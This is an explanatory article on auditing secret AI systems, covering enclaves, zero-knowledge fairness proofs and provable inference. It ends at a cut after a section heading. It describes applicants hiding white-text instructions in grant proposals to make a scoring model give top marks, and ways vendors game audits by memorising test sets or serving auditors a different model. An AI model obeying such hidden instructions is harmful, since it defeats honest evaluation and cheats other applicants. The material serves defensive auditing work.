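Two tests in 2026 used real secrets, as Google DeepMind announced on August 27 in the post *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small proprietary model that Google released in 2025. AVERI, the research institute behind the AI Assurance Levels, used prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, taken from a reserve that the benchmarking group MLCommons had never shown to any model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts, designed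 to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

Isaac and colleagues say that contracts and no-logging rules had long kept outsiders' prompts confidential. An enclave adds protection against accidents, such as test prompts ending up in the data for a later model. Enclaves also no longer have to be slow. Trask and colleagues cite Nvidia's measurements, which put the GPU enclave's computing overhead below 5%, and they found that the main obstacles were legal agreements and code review.

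Their report acknowledges three gaps. Gemini depended on proprietary code that the team could not practically replace, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it or confine it to approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, so the evaluators relied partly on Google for proof that Google couldn't see their prompts. The setup was still better than Google's ordinary interface, which would have given Google the prompts as plain text.

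The public learned almost nothing about the safety of Gemini. According to MINT Research, AVERI graded the answers itself and gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score. AVERI took no payment. Grading outside the enclave may be unavoidable when people have to judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, but the enclave's signature then doesn't cover the grades. A résumé screener's decisions need no such judgment, so the program could calculate the final error rates inside the enclave.

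Enclave testing may be closer to routine use in medical AI. In August 2026, Google Cloud and MLCommons launched a version of MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI, that runs in enclaves. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that developers can have their models tested on real patient data without exposing either the data or the model's code. NIST is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations, partly to inform voluntary standards.

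### Could an applicant check a single decision?

An audit measures how a system treats many people, but a rejected applicant may want to know what happened in their own case. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a way to check individual decisions when a public agency uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency wants to hide the model and its scoring criteria so that applicants don't tailor their proposals to them, while applicants want evidence that the agency used the model and criteria it had approved.

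Under this design, the agency first publishes hashes of the approved model, criteria and instructions in a log that it can't quietly change. An enclave then produces a signed, timestamped record for each proposal. The record contains the score and comments, the measurement of the model and criteria, and hashes of the original file and the text given to the model. If an applicant appeals, an independent board can check that the agency evaluated the right file with the approved system and didn't alter the score later.

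Applicants may hide instructions in a proposal, such as white text telling the model to give top marks. The agency therefore strips out hidden content before the model reads the proposal, and records anything suspicious. The record needs hashes of the proposal from before and after this step. The stripping happens outside the enclave, so the board also has to check that the agency didn't remove anything it should have kept.

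A woman rejected by the résumé screener could use a similar record to have an auditor confirm that the approved model, with a rejection score of 50, processed her résumé as she submitted it. She still wouldn't know whether she was among the 8% of qualified women the model wrongly rejects. As Bicakci puts it, attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision."

Bicakci describes an architecture but does not measure its speed or cost. Bicakci also warns that the agency would have a conflict of interest if it maintained the list of approved versions itself, and would prefer an independent body to do it.

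### What do enclaves in today's products prove?

Companies already use enclaves and similar protections in AI products, mostly to keep customers' data private. When a request is too demanding for an iPhone, Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles it on servers designed so that Apple can't read it. Google Cloud (2026) announced in June that Apple was extending the system to Google's servers, with Intel and Nvidia also involved. Google has a similar service, Private AI Compute, and in September added a memory that works across a user's devices (Google DeepMind, *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory*, 2026).

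Businesses can rent the same kind of protection. According to Bicakci, Microsoft's confidential inferencing service on Azure runs a language model in an enclave and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing, the industry's name for this technology. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) cites tests of language models with up to 70 billion parameters running in enclaves, so size is less of an obstacle than it was for the Cambridge prototype.

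A hospital that sent résumés to an AI screener running in a cloud company's secure enclave could confirm which software would handle them and that the cloud company couldn't read them. It would learn nothing about the screener's error rates, because nobody would have run it on a test set and counted the mistakes. A vendor that advertises "verifiable" AI may be claiming only that the data stays private.

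Even the privacy claim can depend on parts of the system that a reviewer didn't examine. The security firm NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute, but the review didn't cover the underlying enclave platform, which is based on AMD's technology.

### Is the chip maker a better party to trust?

An enclave moves much of the trust from the vendor to the company that made the chip. If the secrets in a chip leak, or the maker mishandles the keys it uses to certify its chips, someone could forge an attestation report. The lowest layers of software are also closed-source, so outsiders can't rebuild them and have to take the maker's word for what they do.

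Trask and colleagues, who include Google employees, answer that a cloud company and a chip maker would have to collude to defeat the protection. They add that the closed software is identical for every user, so a cloud operator can't use it to target one victim. These arguments are decent for the résumé screener, since Intel has no obvious interest in how many qualified women the screener rejects. They are weaker when one company fills several roles, as Amazon does by making the enclave technology and running the cloud.

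Researchers have broken enclave protections when they had physical access to the machine. Intel and AMD have generally replied that their products aren't designed to stop such attacks. Chip makers issue updates for other flaws. The attestation report includes the version of the chip's software, so an auditor can refuse to use a machine that hasn't been updated.

The reply about physical access is reasonable for a customer who rents an enclave in a large company's guarded data center, but poor for an audit on the vendor's own machine, because the vendor has both the access and a reason to cheat. An auditor should therefore insist that a company with no stake in the result host the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues suggest going further and running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that a forger would have to defeat every maker's hardware. But this would put the model and the test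 set in several enclaves, and a flaw in any one of them could expose both.

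## Can a cryptographic proof show that a secret model is fair?

A zero-knowledge proof does a similar job to an enclave's signature but needs no special hardware, so an outsider doesn't have to trust a chip maker. The résumé screener's vendor could use one to prove that its secret model rejected 32 of 400 qualified women in a test, while revealing almost nothing else about the model to an auditor. The proof would establish only what the model did with those 400 résumés. Whether that result shows the model is fair depends on who chose the résumés and what the vendor agreed to measure.

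### What does the proof guarantee?

The prover (here, the vendor) knows the secret, and the verifier (the auditor) checks a statement about it. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) lists three guarantees. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that a prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false statement, even by breaking the rules of the protocol. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true, even if the verifier cheats.

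A vendor can let others check a calculation without showing them the numbers by turning the list of numbers into a polynomial, a curve that passes through all of them. Two different curves, each drawn through a million points, can agree in fewer than a million places. So if the vendor changes a single number, the new curve differs from the old one almost everywhere, and one check at a random place will almost certainly detect the change. With about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ places to choose from, a false list would pass the check about once in 18 trillion attempts. The vendor has to commit to its curve before it learns where the check will be. It also mixes random numbers into the curve, so that the value it discloses there reveals nothing about the list.

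Most of these systems use zkSNARKs, which are short proofs that don't require the prover and verifier to exchange messages. The prover gets the random point by hashing its own commitments, and it can't control the hash's output. Anyone can check the finished proof later.

Some zkSNARKs require trust in a setup ceremony. The ceremony produces public parameters, but it also creates a secret that would let anyone who had it forge proofs. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) used parameters to which more than 75 parties had contributed. A forger would need all of them to cooperate, so one honest participant is enough to prevent this. Other proof systems don't need a ceremony.

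### How does a model become equations?

A proof system works with whole numbers, so the vendor multiplies the model's parameters by a large factor and rounds them. It then writes every step of the calculation into a grid. According to Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the vendor can prove that two cells of the grid are equal, that the values in some cells appear in a fixed table, or that a row satisfies an equation made of additions and multiplications.

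Weighted sums fit this format easily, but comparisons don't. Suppose the screener gives each applicant a whole-number score *s* from 0 to 100 and rejects anyone below 50. The vendor adds a number *r*, which should be 1 for a rejected applicant and 0 for one who advances, and proves that

*r*(1 − *r*) = 0

(1 − *r*)(*s* − 50) + *r*(49 − *s*) is in the table {0, 1, …, 100}

The equation forces *r* to be 0 or 1. If an applicant's score is 46, setting *r* to 1 makes the longer expression equal 3, which is in the table. Setting *r* to 0 would make it −4, which is not in the table, so the vendor can't claim that a rejected applicant advanced. To prove the total, the vendor shows that the values of *r* for the 400 qualified women add up to 32.

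Neural networks need similar treatment because many of them repeatedly replace a negative number *z* with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. The vendor can prove that *c* is the right result by showing that *c*(*c* − *z*) = 0 and that neither *c* nor *c* − *z* is negative. A large network performs millions of such steps for every résumé, which is the main reason proving a result takes so much longer than computing it.

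The rounding can also make a model less accurate. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues found that rounding down instead of to the nearest number could lower an image classifier's accuracy by 11 percentage points. With their better method, the models they trained lost 0.5 to 0.7 points of accuracy. Even so, a proof applies to the rounded model, so if employers use the original, a few applicants near the cutoff may get a different decision from the one the vendor proved.

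### How would the vendor prove its error rate?

For the résumé screener, the protocol has four steps:

1. The vendor publishes a commitment to its parameters, its rejection score and the code that turns a résumé into numbers.
2. The auditor draws a fresh sample of 400 qualified men and 400 qualified women and sends the vendor their résumés.
3. The vendor runs the model and produces a proof that the committed model rejected 20 of these men and 32 of these women. The individual scores and decisions stay secret.
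4. The auditor checks the proof, which usually takes between a few milliseconds and a few seconds.

The vendor sees the test résumés, which an enclave would have hidden from it. The auditor therefore needs permission to share them and new résumés for the next test.

The auditor learns a little more than the two totals. In the systems by South and colleagues and by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the proof also reveals the model's general architecture, such as the type of network. *FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a vendor that considers even this a secret could pad the model with dummy neurons and layers.

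The vendor also has to decide how much to publish. South and colleagues describe a simple bundle that contains a proof of every output. Readers can use it to calculate any measure, including ones the vendor never considered, but a competitor can use the same outputs to train a copy of the model. With a further proof, the vendor can add up the outputs and reveal only the totals. This is better for the vendor, but a reader who later wonders how the screener treats people with career breaks has to ask the vendor for another proof.

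### Why must the vendor commit before it sees the test cases?

If the auditor sent the résumés before the vendor committed to a model, the vendor could build one that has memorized good answers for those 800 people and treats everyone else however the vendor likes. The vendor could then commit to this model and prove that the model rejected 20 of the 400 men and 20 of the 400 women. Soundness wouldn't prevent this, because it only guards against proofs of false statements, and this statement is true.

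Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that this works. They built models that were more than 99% accurate on the audit data but less than 30% accurate on new cases from the same population. In their fairness tests, the gap between two groups' selection rates was close to 0 in the audit and close to 1 afterwards. Most of these models were decision trees, though preliminary experiments suggested that neural networks are vulnerable too. A proof that the vendor trained the model correctly would not have exposed the problem, because the vendor had prepared the training data to produce this result. Two standard statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data also failed to expose it.

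They also examined nine earlier schemes for proving facts about secret models and found six at least partly vulnerable, often because the schemes allowed a public test set that a vendor could study in advance. The mathematics of those schemes is sound, but their proofs cover only a fixed set of cases, and the auditor wants to know how the model will treat future applicants.

If the vendor commits first and the auditor then samples at random, the results do say something about future applicants, within a margin of error. Luck and colleagues give a rule for it. An auditor who wants an error rate of at most *t* accepts any measured rate up to *t* + *δ*, and can then be confident that the true rate is at most *t* + 2*δ*. With *n* test cases, the chance of wrongly failing a good model, or of passing one whose true rate is above *t* + 2*δ*, is at most

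2*e*^(−2*nδ*²)

With 10,000 cases and a *δ* of 2 percentage points, the chance that the measured rate differs from the true rate by more than *δ* is less than 1 in 1,000. To check the advertised 5%, the auditor would accept a measured rate of up to 7% and could rule out a true rate above 9%. With only 400 women, *δ* would have to be almost 10 points for the same confidence. Because the rule has to work for error rates of any size, it is stricter than necessary for rare errors. But a proof does not remove sampling error, so the 95% interval for the women's rate is still about 5.3% to 10.7%.

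### What have researchers managed to prove?

The main systems prove quite different things, so their speeds aren't directly comparable:

| System | What the proof shows | Largest or typical model | Cost of proving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable evaluations (2024) | The committed model gave certain outputs, or had a certain error rate, on certain test cases | Language model with 250,000 parameters | 0.1 seconds to 46 minutes per case |
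| ZkAudit (2024) | The vendor trained the committed model on committed data, and an agreed calculation on either gave a certain result | Image classifiers, small recommender system | From under $1 to thousands of dollars per audit |
| FairProof (2024) | One person's result doesn't depend on sex or race, even if their other details change slightly | Networks with about ten hidden neurons | About 1.2 minutes per person on one credit dataset |
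| OATH (2024) | Selection rates differ by no more than a set amount, first on test data and later among real users | 42.5 million parameters | 9.7 seconds per user |
| FairZK (2025) | The gap between two groups' average scores is below a calculated bound | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds in total |

The verifiable evaluations of South and colleagues come closest to the protocol above. They require a separate proof for each test case, so the total proving time grows with the number of cases. At the reported speeds, proving all 2,000 of the screener's decisions would take a little over three minutes for a simple regression. For their small language model, it would take 64 days on one machine, although a vendor could divide the work among many. A single proof for that model required a 219-gigabyte key. Later systems can prove single responses from much larger language models, but measuring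 an error rate requires proving thousands of responses.

ZkAudit also covers how the model was trained. The vendor commits to its training data, proves step by step that training on it produced the committed model, and then answers questions about the data or the model. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated that it would cost $8,456 to train a film recommender twice and prove how a change to its inputs or settings affected the recommendations. An auditor could use such a proof to check whether the screener would reject fewer women if the vendor had left career breaks out of the training data.

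ZkAudit's "demographic disparity" audit labels each item in the training set and publishes summary statistics. For a hiring model, these would show how many of the training résumés came from women, but not how often the model wrongly rejects women. The $108 price comes from running the audit on 1,020 photos of flowers. ZkAudit also can't detect whether the vendor manipulated the training data before committing to it.

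According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), proving how a vendor trained a model is much harder than proving what the finished model does. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids most of that work for language models. The vendor proves only that the finished model reaches a stated target on data the auditor chose, and leaves the training data out of the proof. This is also more useful than a proof of training to someone who cares about error rates. The prototype measures the resources needed for the main operations in a language model.

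### Can a proof show that one decision was fair?

FairProof gives each person a certificate about their own result. It uses a measure called local individual fairness. If *x*\* is the applicant and *f* is the model, the certificate contains a number *ε* such that

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*\*) for every *x* whose non-sensitive details are within a distance *ε* of the applicant's

The sensitive details, such as sex, can take any value. A woman rejected by the screener would therefore learn that it would also have rejected a man with the same résumé, or with one that differed by up to *ε*. To reduce computation, Yadav and colleagues prove a conservatively low value of *ε*, so the model may treat people more consistently than the certificate shows.

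An applicant's FairProof certificate doesn't show that the decision about her was right. A screener that rejected everybody would get perfect certificates. FairProof would also miss a screener that penalizes career breaks, because a woman with a five-year break doesn't count as close to a man without one. If the applicant's sex isn't an input to the model, changing it can't affect the result, so the certificate measures only how sensitive the model is to small changes in the other inputs.

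FairProof is also hard to scale. Its proving time grows exponentially with the number of neurons, according to *Certified but Private* (2026), which offers a faster way to prove similar local guarantees.

### Can the vendor prove fairness among its real users?

OATH measures groups instead of individuals. Its basic measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' selection rates:

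| P(advanced given man) − P(advanced given woman) | ≤ *θ*

where *θ* is a public limit. The screener's gap is 2 percentage points, so it would pass with a limit of 5. To compare false rejection rates, the auditor has to count only qualified applicants, which gives 95% against 92% and a gap of 3 points. Cryptographers call this version equal opportunity.

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) lets the vendor choose the data for the initial proof, which would normally be a serious weakness, but compensates with a later check. Each user sends the auditor a hash of their query and the answer they received, and keeps a signed copy in case of a dispute. The vendor then proves that the gap among these real users is also within the limit. A vendor that had picked easy data for the initial proof would probably fail this check.

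The auditor needs proofs for only a random sample of answers, 7,600 in the setting that Zhang and colleagues describe, to be confident that the vendor used the committed model for nearly all users. Users notice hardly any delay, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that the vendor needs a total of 115 days of computing for a model with 42.5 million parameters. That is consistent with OATH's figure of 9.7 seconds per user if the computing time is spread over about a million users.

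OATH would need some changes before it suited hiring. It assumes that the vendor, the users and the auditor don't collude and that the vendor can't invent users. If the employer counted as the user, it could help the vendor by leaving out applicants whose results would reveal unfairness, so applicants should send the hashes themselves. OATH also lets the vendor reduce the gap by giving each group its own cutoff score, which US law forbids for employment tests. The later check works only for selection rates, unless somebody assesses which of the real applicants were qualified.

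### How does FairZK avoid running the model?

FairZK is fast because its proof doesn't use test cases. The vendor proves that it correctly performed a calculation on the model's parameters and a few population statistics, so the proving time depends on the size of the model and not on the number of applicants. Zhang and colleagues suggest taking the statistics from census reports or from a dataset whose owner proves them correct.

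For a simple model that adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1, the bound is

gap in average scores ≤ 0.25 × |Σ *wᵢδᵢ*| + 0.5 × Σ |*wᵢ*|*Δᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of feature *i*, *δᵢ* is the difference between the two groups' averages for that feature, and *Δᵢ* is the largest distance between anyone's value and their group's average. The 0.25 is the steepest slope of the curve that converts sums into scores.

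Suppose the screener uses only two features. Years of experience have a weight of 0.4, men have one more year on average, and nobody is more than ten years from their group's average. A career break has a weight of −1, and 5% of qualified men and 25% of qualified women have taken one. The part of the bound that compares averages is 0.25 × (0.4 + 0.2), or 0.15. The part that allows for differences between individuals is 0.5 × (4 + 0.95), or about 2.5, which brings the bound to about 2.6. Scores run from 0 to 1, so two average scores can't differ by more than 1, and the vendor's proof would be valid but would only show something that is true of every possible screener.

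The same problem occurs with real data. For a neural network, FairZK repeats the calculation layer by layer and allows for the most each layer could increase a difference, so the bound can become very loose. Zhang and colleagues trained two networks on a standard dataset of American incomes. One had a real selection gap of 0.7 percentage points and a fairness score of 54.79, and the other had a gap of 9.5 points and a score of 56.99. A network trained on German credit data had a gap of 1.4 points and a score of 301.

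Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are far above 1, and call tighter bounds an open problem. But within each set of three networks, the score fell as the real gap fell, so it may be useful for comparing versions of one model. Zhang and colleagues also propose publishing reference scores for public models with the same architecture. These might give readers some idea of what a score of 55 means, but wouldn't prove that any particular gap is small.

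The bound also applies to average scores, not to the decisions applicants care about. Suppose every woman scores 0.49, half the men score 0.98 and the other half score 0. The averages are identical, but with a cutoff of 0.5, the screener advances half the men and no women.

FairZK has one advantage over a test, which is that its bound holds for any group of people who match the statistics, so there is no test set for the vendor to memorize. But the statistics still have to describe the people the model will be used on, and a census doesn't show who applies for nursing jobs at a particular hospital. FairZK took 343 seconds on an ordinary laptop to generate a proof for a network with 47 million parameters. That is impressively fast, but the speed isn't evidence that a network of that size is fair.

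### What can go wrong with a valid proof?

The vendor and auditor have to agree on the fairness measure before the vendor builds the proof. If they choose the gap in selection rates, the screener passes with a 2-point gap, and the proof hides the data readers would need to calculate the false rejection rates. Because this secrecy can hide a poor choice of measure, the auditor should choose the measures and publish the list in advance. A proof of the wrong formula is still valid, so somebody also has to read the equations, just as somebody has to read an enclave's test program.

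A proof also cannot correct a badly chosen test set, such as one that leaves out career breaks. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for bank supervision that used real American mortgage records, in which a special code had been left among the ordinary numbers by mistake. The code distorted both the proving process and the fairness figure, so a proof on the uncleaned records would have certified the wrong figure. The team traced the cause and published a rule for cleaning the data.

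After the cleaning, Uddin and colleagues split 32,768 records into 32 batches and proved the gap in each batch in less than four seconds. The combined gap was within 0.29 percentage points of the true gap in the data they had set aside. However, they tested only one class of model. They also haven't implemented part of their proposed protection against a bank that picks favorable records. The prototype drew its sample using a fixed, published string instead of one the bank couldn't know in advance.

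### Do vendors or regulators use these proofs?

The fairness systems described here are research prototypes, and evidence from bank supervision suggests that everyday practice is far behind them. According to Uddin and colleagues, American banks still send examiners documents such as validation reports, and sometimes the model's parameters and customers' data. Their prototype is meant to replace some of that exchange. They matched nine requirements based on supervisory guidance to statements that a bank could prove, but implemented only two of the statistical ones: the gap in selection rates and how well predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. Some of the others are poorly suited to proof. For example, a proof that independent people reviewed the model would give the examiner little more than the reviewer's digital signature.

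Uddin and colleagues report that companies that want to show compliance without revealing data mostly use enclaves, because enclaves run at close to normal speed and don't require anyone to rewrite a model as equations. They regard the choice between an enclave's speed and a proof's independence from chip makers as a policy decision.

For a large language model that reads free text, an enclave is more practical today than a cryptographic proof. But the vendor of a screener that combines a few dozen numbers could prove 2,000 decisions in minutes, so computing time is a poor excuse for not doing so. The vendor would still need an auditor with fresh résumés and a defensible list of who is qualified, neither of which cryptography can provide.

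## How can a customer know that the tested model is the one in use?

An auditor can show that one version of the résumé screener wrongly rejected 8% of qualified women in a test. But a hospital that buys the screener receives only decisions, and can't tell from them which version it is using. To rely on the audit, the hospital needs evidence that the decisions it receives come from the tested version.

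### Why might the two differ?

The most innocent reason for a difference between the tested model and the one in use is an update. The vendor may have fixed a bug or retrained the model since the test, and customers usually want both.

A provider may also change the model to save money. It can run the model with less precise numbers (quantization), which is cheaper but changes some of the answers, or send some requests to a smaller model. If the screener's vendor rents its language model through a routing service, which passes requests on to other companies' models, the service could make the switch without telling anyone, including the vendor. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also considers an attacker who has tampered with the answers.

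A model's parameters can stay the same while the settings around them change. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* gives the example of Claude Fable, an Anthropic model. According to its June 9 system card, Fable's performance would silently get worse if a classifier detected that someone was using it to develop frontier language models, which the terms of service forbade. Forethought concludes that AI companies should take guarantees about how they run a model as seriously as their specifications of how it should behave.

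A company can also give testers a different version of a model from the one its customers use. In April 2025 Meta entered Chatbot Arena with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation, and released a different version to the public. The screener's vendor could do this more discreetly by recognizing the auditor's account and serving it a different model.

### Can a customer tell from the answers?

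A customer can sometimes detect a substituted model, but a provider that cheats carefully can make this very hard. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) evaluated statistical tests on a model's text, benchmark scores, and log probabilities, which show how likely each token was under the model. It applied them to quantized models, to providers that substituted another model at random, and to providers that evaded benchmarks. Text alone was unreliable when the change was subtle or the provider adapted to the test. Log probabilities gave stronger evidence, but customers often can't get them.

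Random substitution is hard to detect because it may change the overall error rate only slightly. Suppose the vendor sends a tenth of all résumés to a cheap model that wrongly rejects 20% of qualified women. The overall share of qualified women wrongly rejected rises from 8% to 9.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the hospital would need about 8,600 qualified women from before the switch and as many from after it.

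The hospital would get a much better test by submitting the same résumés twice. If the cheap model disagrees with the tested one on 15% of résumés, about 30 of the original 2,000 decisions will change. A screener that always gives the same answer to the same résumé should produce no changes. But the vendor could recognize the repeated résumés and send them to the tested model. A legitimate bug fix would also change some decisions.

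Honest changes are a problem for text-based tests too. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, notes that providers legitimately alter a model's output through undocumented settings, such as how much randomness they allow or what standing instructions they add. To distinguish these changes from partial substitution of another model, it assumes that a settings change shifts the whole batch of answers, while substitution adds individual answers that look odd for the claimed model. In its experiments, the method detected low rates of substitution with few queries and kept false alarms under control. This is promising for chatbots, but a screener that returns only "advance" or "reject" gives such a test almost no information, and outsiders have no copy of a secret model to help them judge which answers are odd.

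### Can somebody rerun the request?

An auditor who has the tested model could rerun a request and compare the results. Graphics chips complicate this because they round as they add, and they don't always add in the same order. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if the chip adds from left to right, because it rounds 1,004 down each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Two runs of the same model on the same request can therefore produce slightly different internal numbers, whose hashes won't match.

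TOPLOC, a method the company Prime Intellect published in 2025, replaces the exact hash with a fingerprint that tolerates small differences. For every 32 tokens of a reply, the provider records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer. The checker runs the same text through the model and tests whether most of the positions match and the values are close. In the developers' experiments, this caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens. Checking a reply is faster than generating it because the model can process a finished text all at once.

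The checker needs the model's parameters, though. If the screener is secret, an auditor under a non-disclosure agreement or an enclave has to do the checking, and the hospital has to trust it. The evidence is also statistical, so a provider might find a calculation that takes less computing and still yields a fingerprint close enough to pass.

Commit-then-spot-check schemes, such as CommitLLM, reduce the checker's work. The provider saves the intermediate numbers from each request and commits to them before the checker chooses which ones to inspect. The provider must then reveal the chosen numbers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes this kind of sampling because full proofs could take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters.

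A checker can test even a large step cheaply. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying a table of parameters *W* by a list of numbers *x* to get a new list *y*. The checker picks a secret random list *r*, calculates *rW* once in advance, and then tests whether

*r* · *y* = (*rW*) · *x*

For instance, let *W* have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and let *x* be (4, 5), so the right answer *y* is (13, 15). If *r* is (7, 2), then *rW* is (14, 13) and both sides equal 121. If the provider reported (13, 16), the left side would be 123. For a table with 5,000 rows and columns, the test takes 10,000 multiplications instead of 25 million.

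Spot checks can miss a single alteration. If a provider falsifies one step in 1,000 in a reply and the checker inspects ten, the checker will miss it 99% of the time. If the provider does this in 500 replies and the checker inspects ten steps in each, the chance of catching it at least once is over 99%. The method therefore suits a regulator who wants to deter systematic cheating better than an applicant who wants certainty about one decision. The values opened for inspection also disclose a little about the model, so a vendor with secrets would probably want the checker bound to confidentiality.

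### What does FlashProve prove?

A full cryptographic proof covers every step of the model's computation, and the checker never needs the model's parameters. Lagrange Labs' *DeepProve* produces such proofs for whole replies from language models, including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2. A start-up called Attestable announced another system in August 2026. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Attestable described its speed measurements as alpha results and has published no code that would let others repeat them.

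Anthropic released the code of its own system, FlashProve, in November 2026. It had earlier promised to build a prototype that could "sign" a model's outputs, as the page for the *AViD Workshop 2026* recalls. The developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, whose 400 billion parameters are public. 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, describes the process in detail:

1. The provider encodes the parameters and publishes a commitment to them. This takes about 39 minutes.
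2. The provider answers requests as usual.
3. Afterwards, separate hardware repeats the calculation for a request, records each multiplication and rounding step, and generates a proof that they used the committed parameters and followed the rules.
4. The customer checks the proof on an ordinary processor, using the commitment, the input and the output.

*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that one commitment lasts for about 16 million requests. The proof hides the model's parameters and intermediate numbers, but not its architecture.

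In the main test, each proof covered a single output token and showed that the committed model scored that token higher than any other after a given prompt. The developers also tried checking every token of a reply and found no measurable difference in proving time. These proofs do not show whether the answer is correct or fair.

The proof also doesn't show which model wrote the answer. If a cheaper substitute happens to choose the same token as the committed model, the provider can repeat the calculation with the committed model and produce a valid proof. A customer who paid for the better model might object, but an applicant still gets the decision the tested model would have made.

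Several restrictions limit what FlashProve can cover today:

- The prompt and reply together can't exceed 1,024 tokens. A one-page résumé with short instructions would usually fit, but a long academic CV wouldn't.
- The model has to be a mixture of experts, as Blanco (2026), in *FlashProve*, points out. In each such layer of Maverick, a router picks one of 128 blocks of parameters for each token, and one shared block always runs. Only about 17 billion parameters are active for any token, and FlashProve saves work by proving only the active ones, along with the router's choice.
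- The calculation has to use whole numbers, as in other proof systems, so the developers converted a public version of Maverick with 4-bit parameters. A provider that serves a version with different rounding may sometimes give an honest answer that it can't prove.
- The tested rule is that the model picks the top-scoring token. That suits a screener, but chatbots usually choose at random among several likely tokens.

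The checker also needs the complete input. If the vendor adds secret instructions to each résumé, the hospital can't check the proof without seeing them, so an auditor would have to verify the proof instead.

### How expensive is a proof?

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve generated proofs at about 110 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 chip. Each proof was about 19 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one.

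The speed depends on batching. A single proof took about 58 seconds, at 17.6 tokens per second, but a batch of 24 took about 223 seconds, or just over nine seconds each. The figure of 110 tokens per second also includes tokens in the prompt. When the developers had every token of the reply checked and counted only those, the speed was 39.1 tokens per second.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, writes that proving takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally. 孙 specifies that the multiple was 72 for a batch of 24 and 94 at the heaviest load tested, and that the comparison was with prefill, the stage in which a model reads its prompt. Writing a reply uses a chip much less efficiently than prefill, so the multiple for a long reply would probably be lower if the comparison included both stages. The proving and ordinary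 runs also used different versions of Maverick, and the ordinary software used 8-bit numbers on eight H100s. For a screener that reads a page and writes one token, nearly all the work is prefill, so the multiple measured against prefill is the fair one.

It is still a large improvement. An earlier open-source system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, and its proof was 93.6 gigabytes. VerInf ran on a much smaller machine and proved a somewhat different task, so the comparison exaggerates the difference between the methods.

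FlashProve relies on hash functions, so customers don't have to trust a chip maker or a setup ceremony, though they still have to trust the checking program. The developers proved its main security properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but they don't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the same system. Pogorelec notes that somebody still has to compare the three by hand.

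Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress", and customers could use it only if providers cooperated. Customers would also get the proof after the answer, which is too late if an attacker has already sent them something harmful. The delay matters less in hiring than in most uses, since the hospital could wait a day before sending rejection letters.

### How would the proofs join the audit?

A published certificate of test results, like the one South and colleagues propose, should name the commitment, so that anyone can check later decisions against the same model. Suppose the screener runs on a model like Maverick and gives each résumé a whole-number score from 0 to 100, which fits in one token. The process could be:

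1. The vendor commits to the parameters, the standing instructions, the code that prepares résumés and the rejection score.
2. The auditor tests the committed system and issues a certificate with the commitment, the date, the kind of job and the result, "20 of 400 men, 32 of 400 women".
3. The hospital keeps its own record of every résumé and decision.
4. Each month, after the decisions are final, the auditor picks some at random and asks the vendor to prove their scores.
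5. The auditor checks the proofs against the commitment in the certificate, and confirms that the vendor prepared the résumés and applied the rejection score as agreed.

If 1% of decisions differ from what the tested system would have decided, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The vendor can't produce a valid proof for such a decision. At FlashProve's batch speed, generating 300 proofs would take one H100 about 47 minutes, and checking them one after another would take the auditor about an hour and a half.

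Even with a 1% limit on changed decisions, the wrongful rejection rate for qualified women could rise by five percentage points, from 8% to 13%. This would happen if all the changed decisions were wrongful rejections of qualified women, who are a fifth of the applicants in the invented test. To rule out a rise of more than one point, the auditor should draw about 750 résumés from women alone. Those proofs would take just under two hours of computing.

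The commitment has to include the standing instructions, because otherwise the vendor could add "prefer candidates without gaps in employment" after the audit and every proof would still be valid.

### When does an update need a new test?

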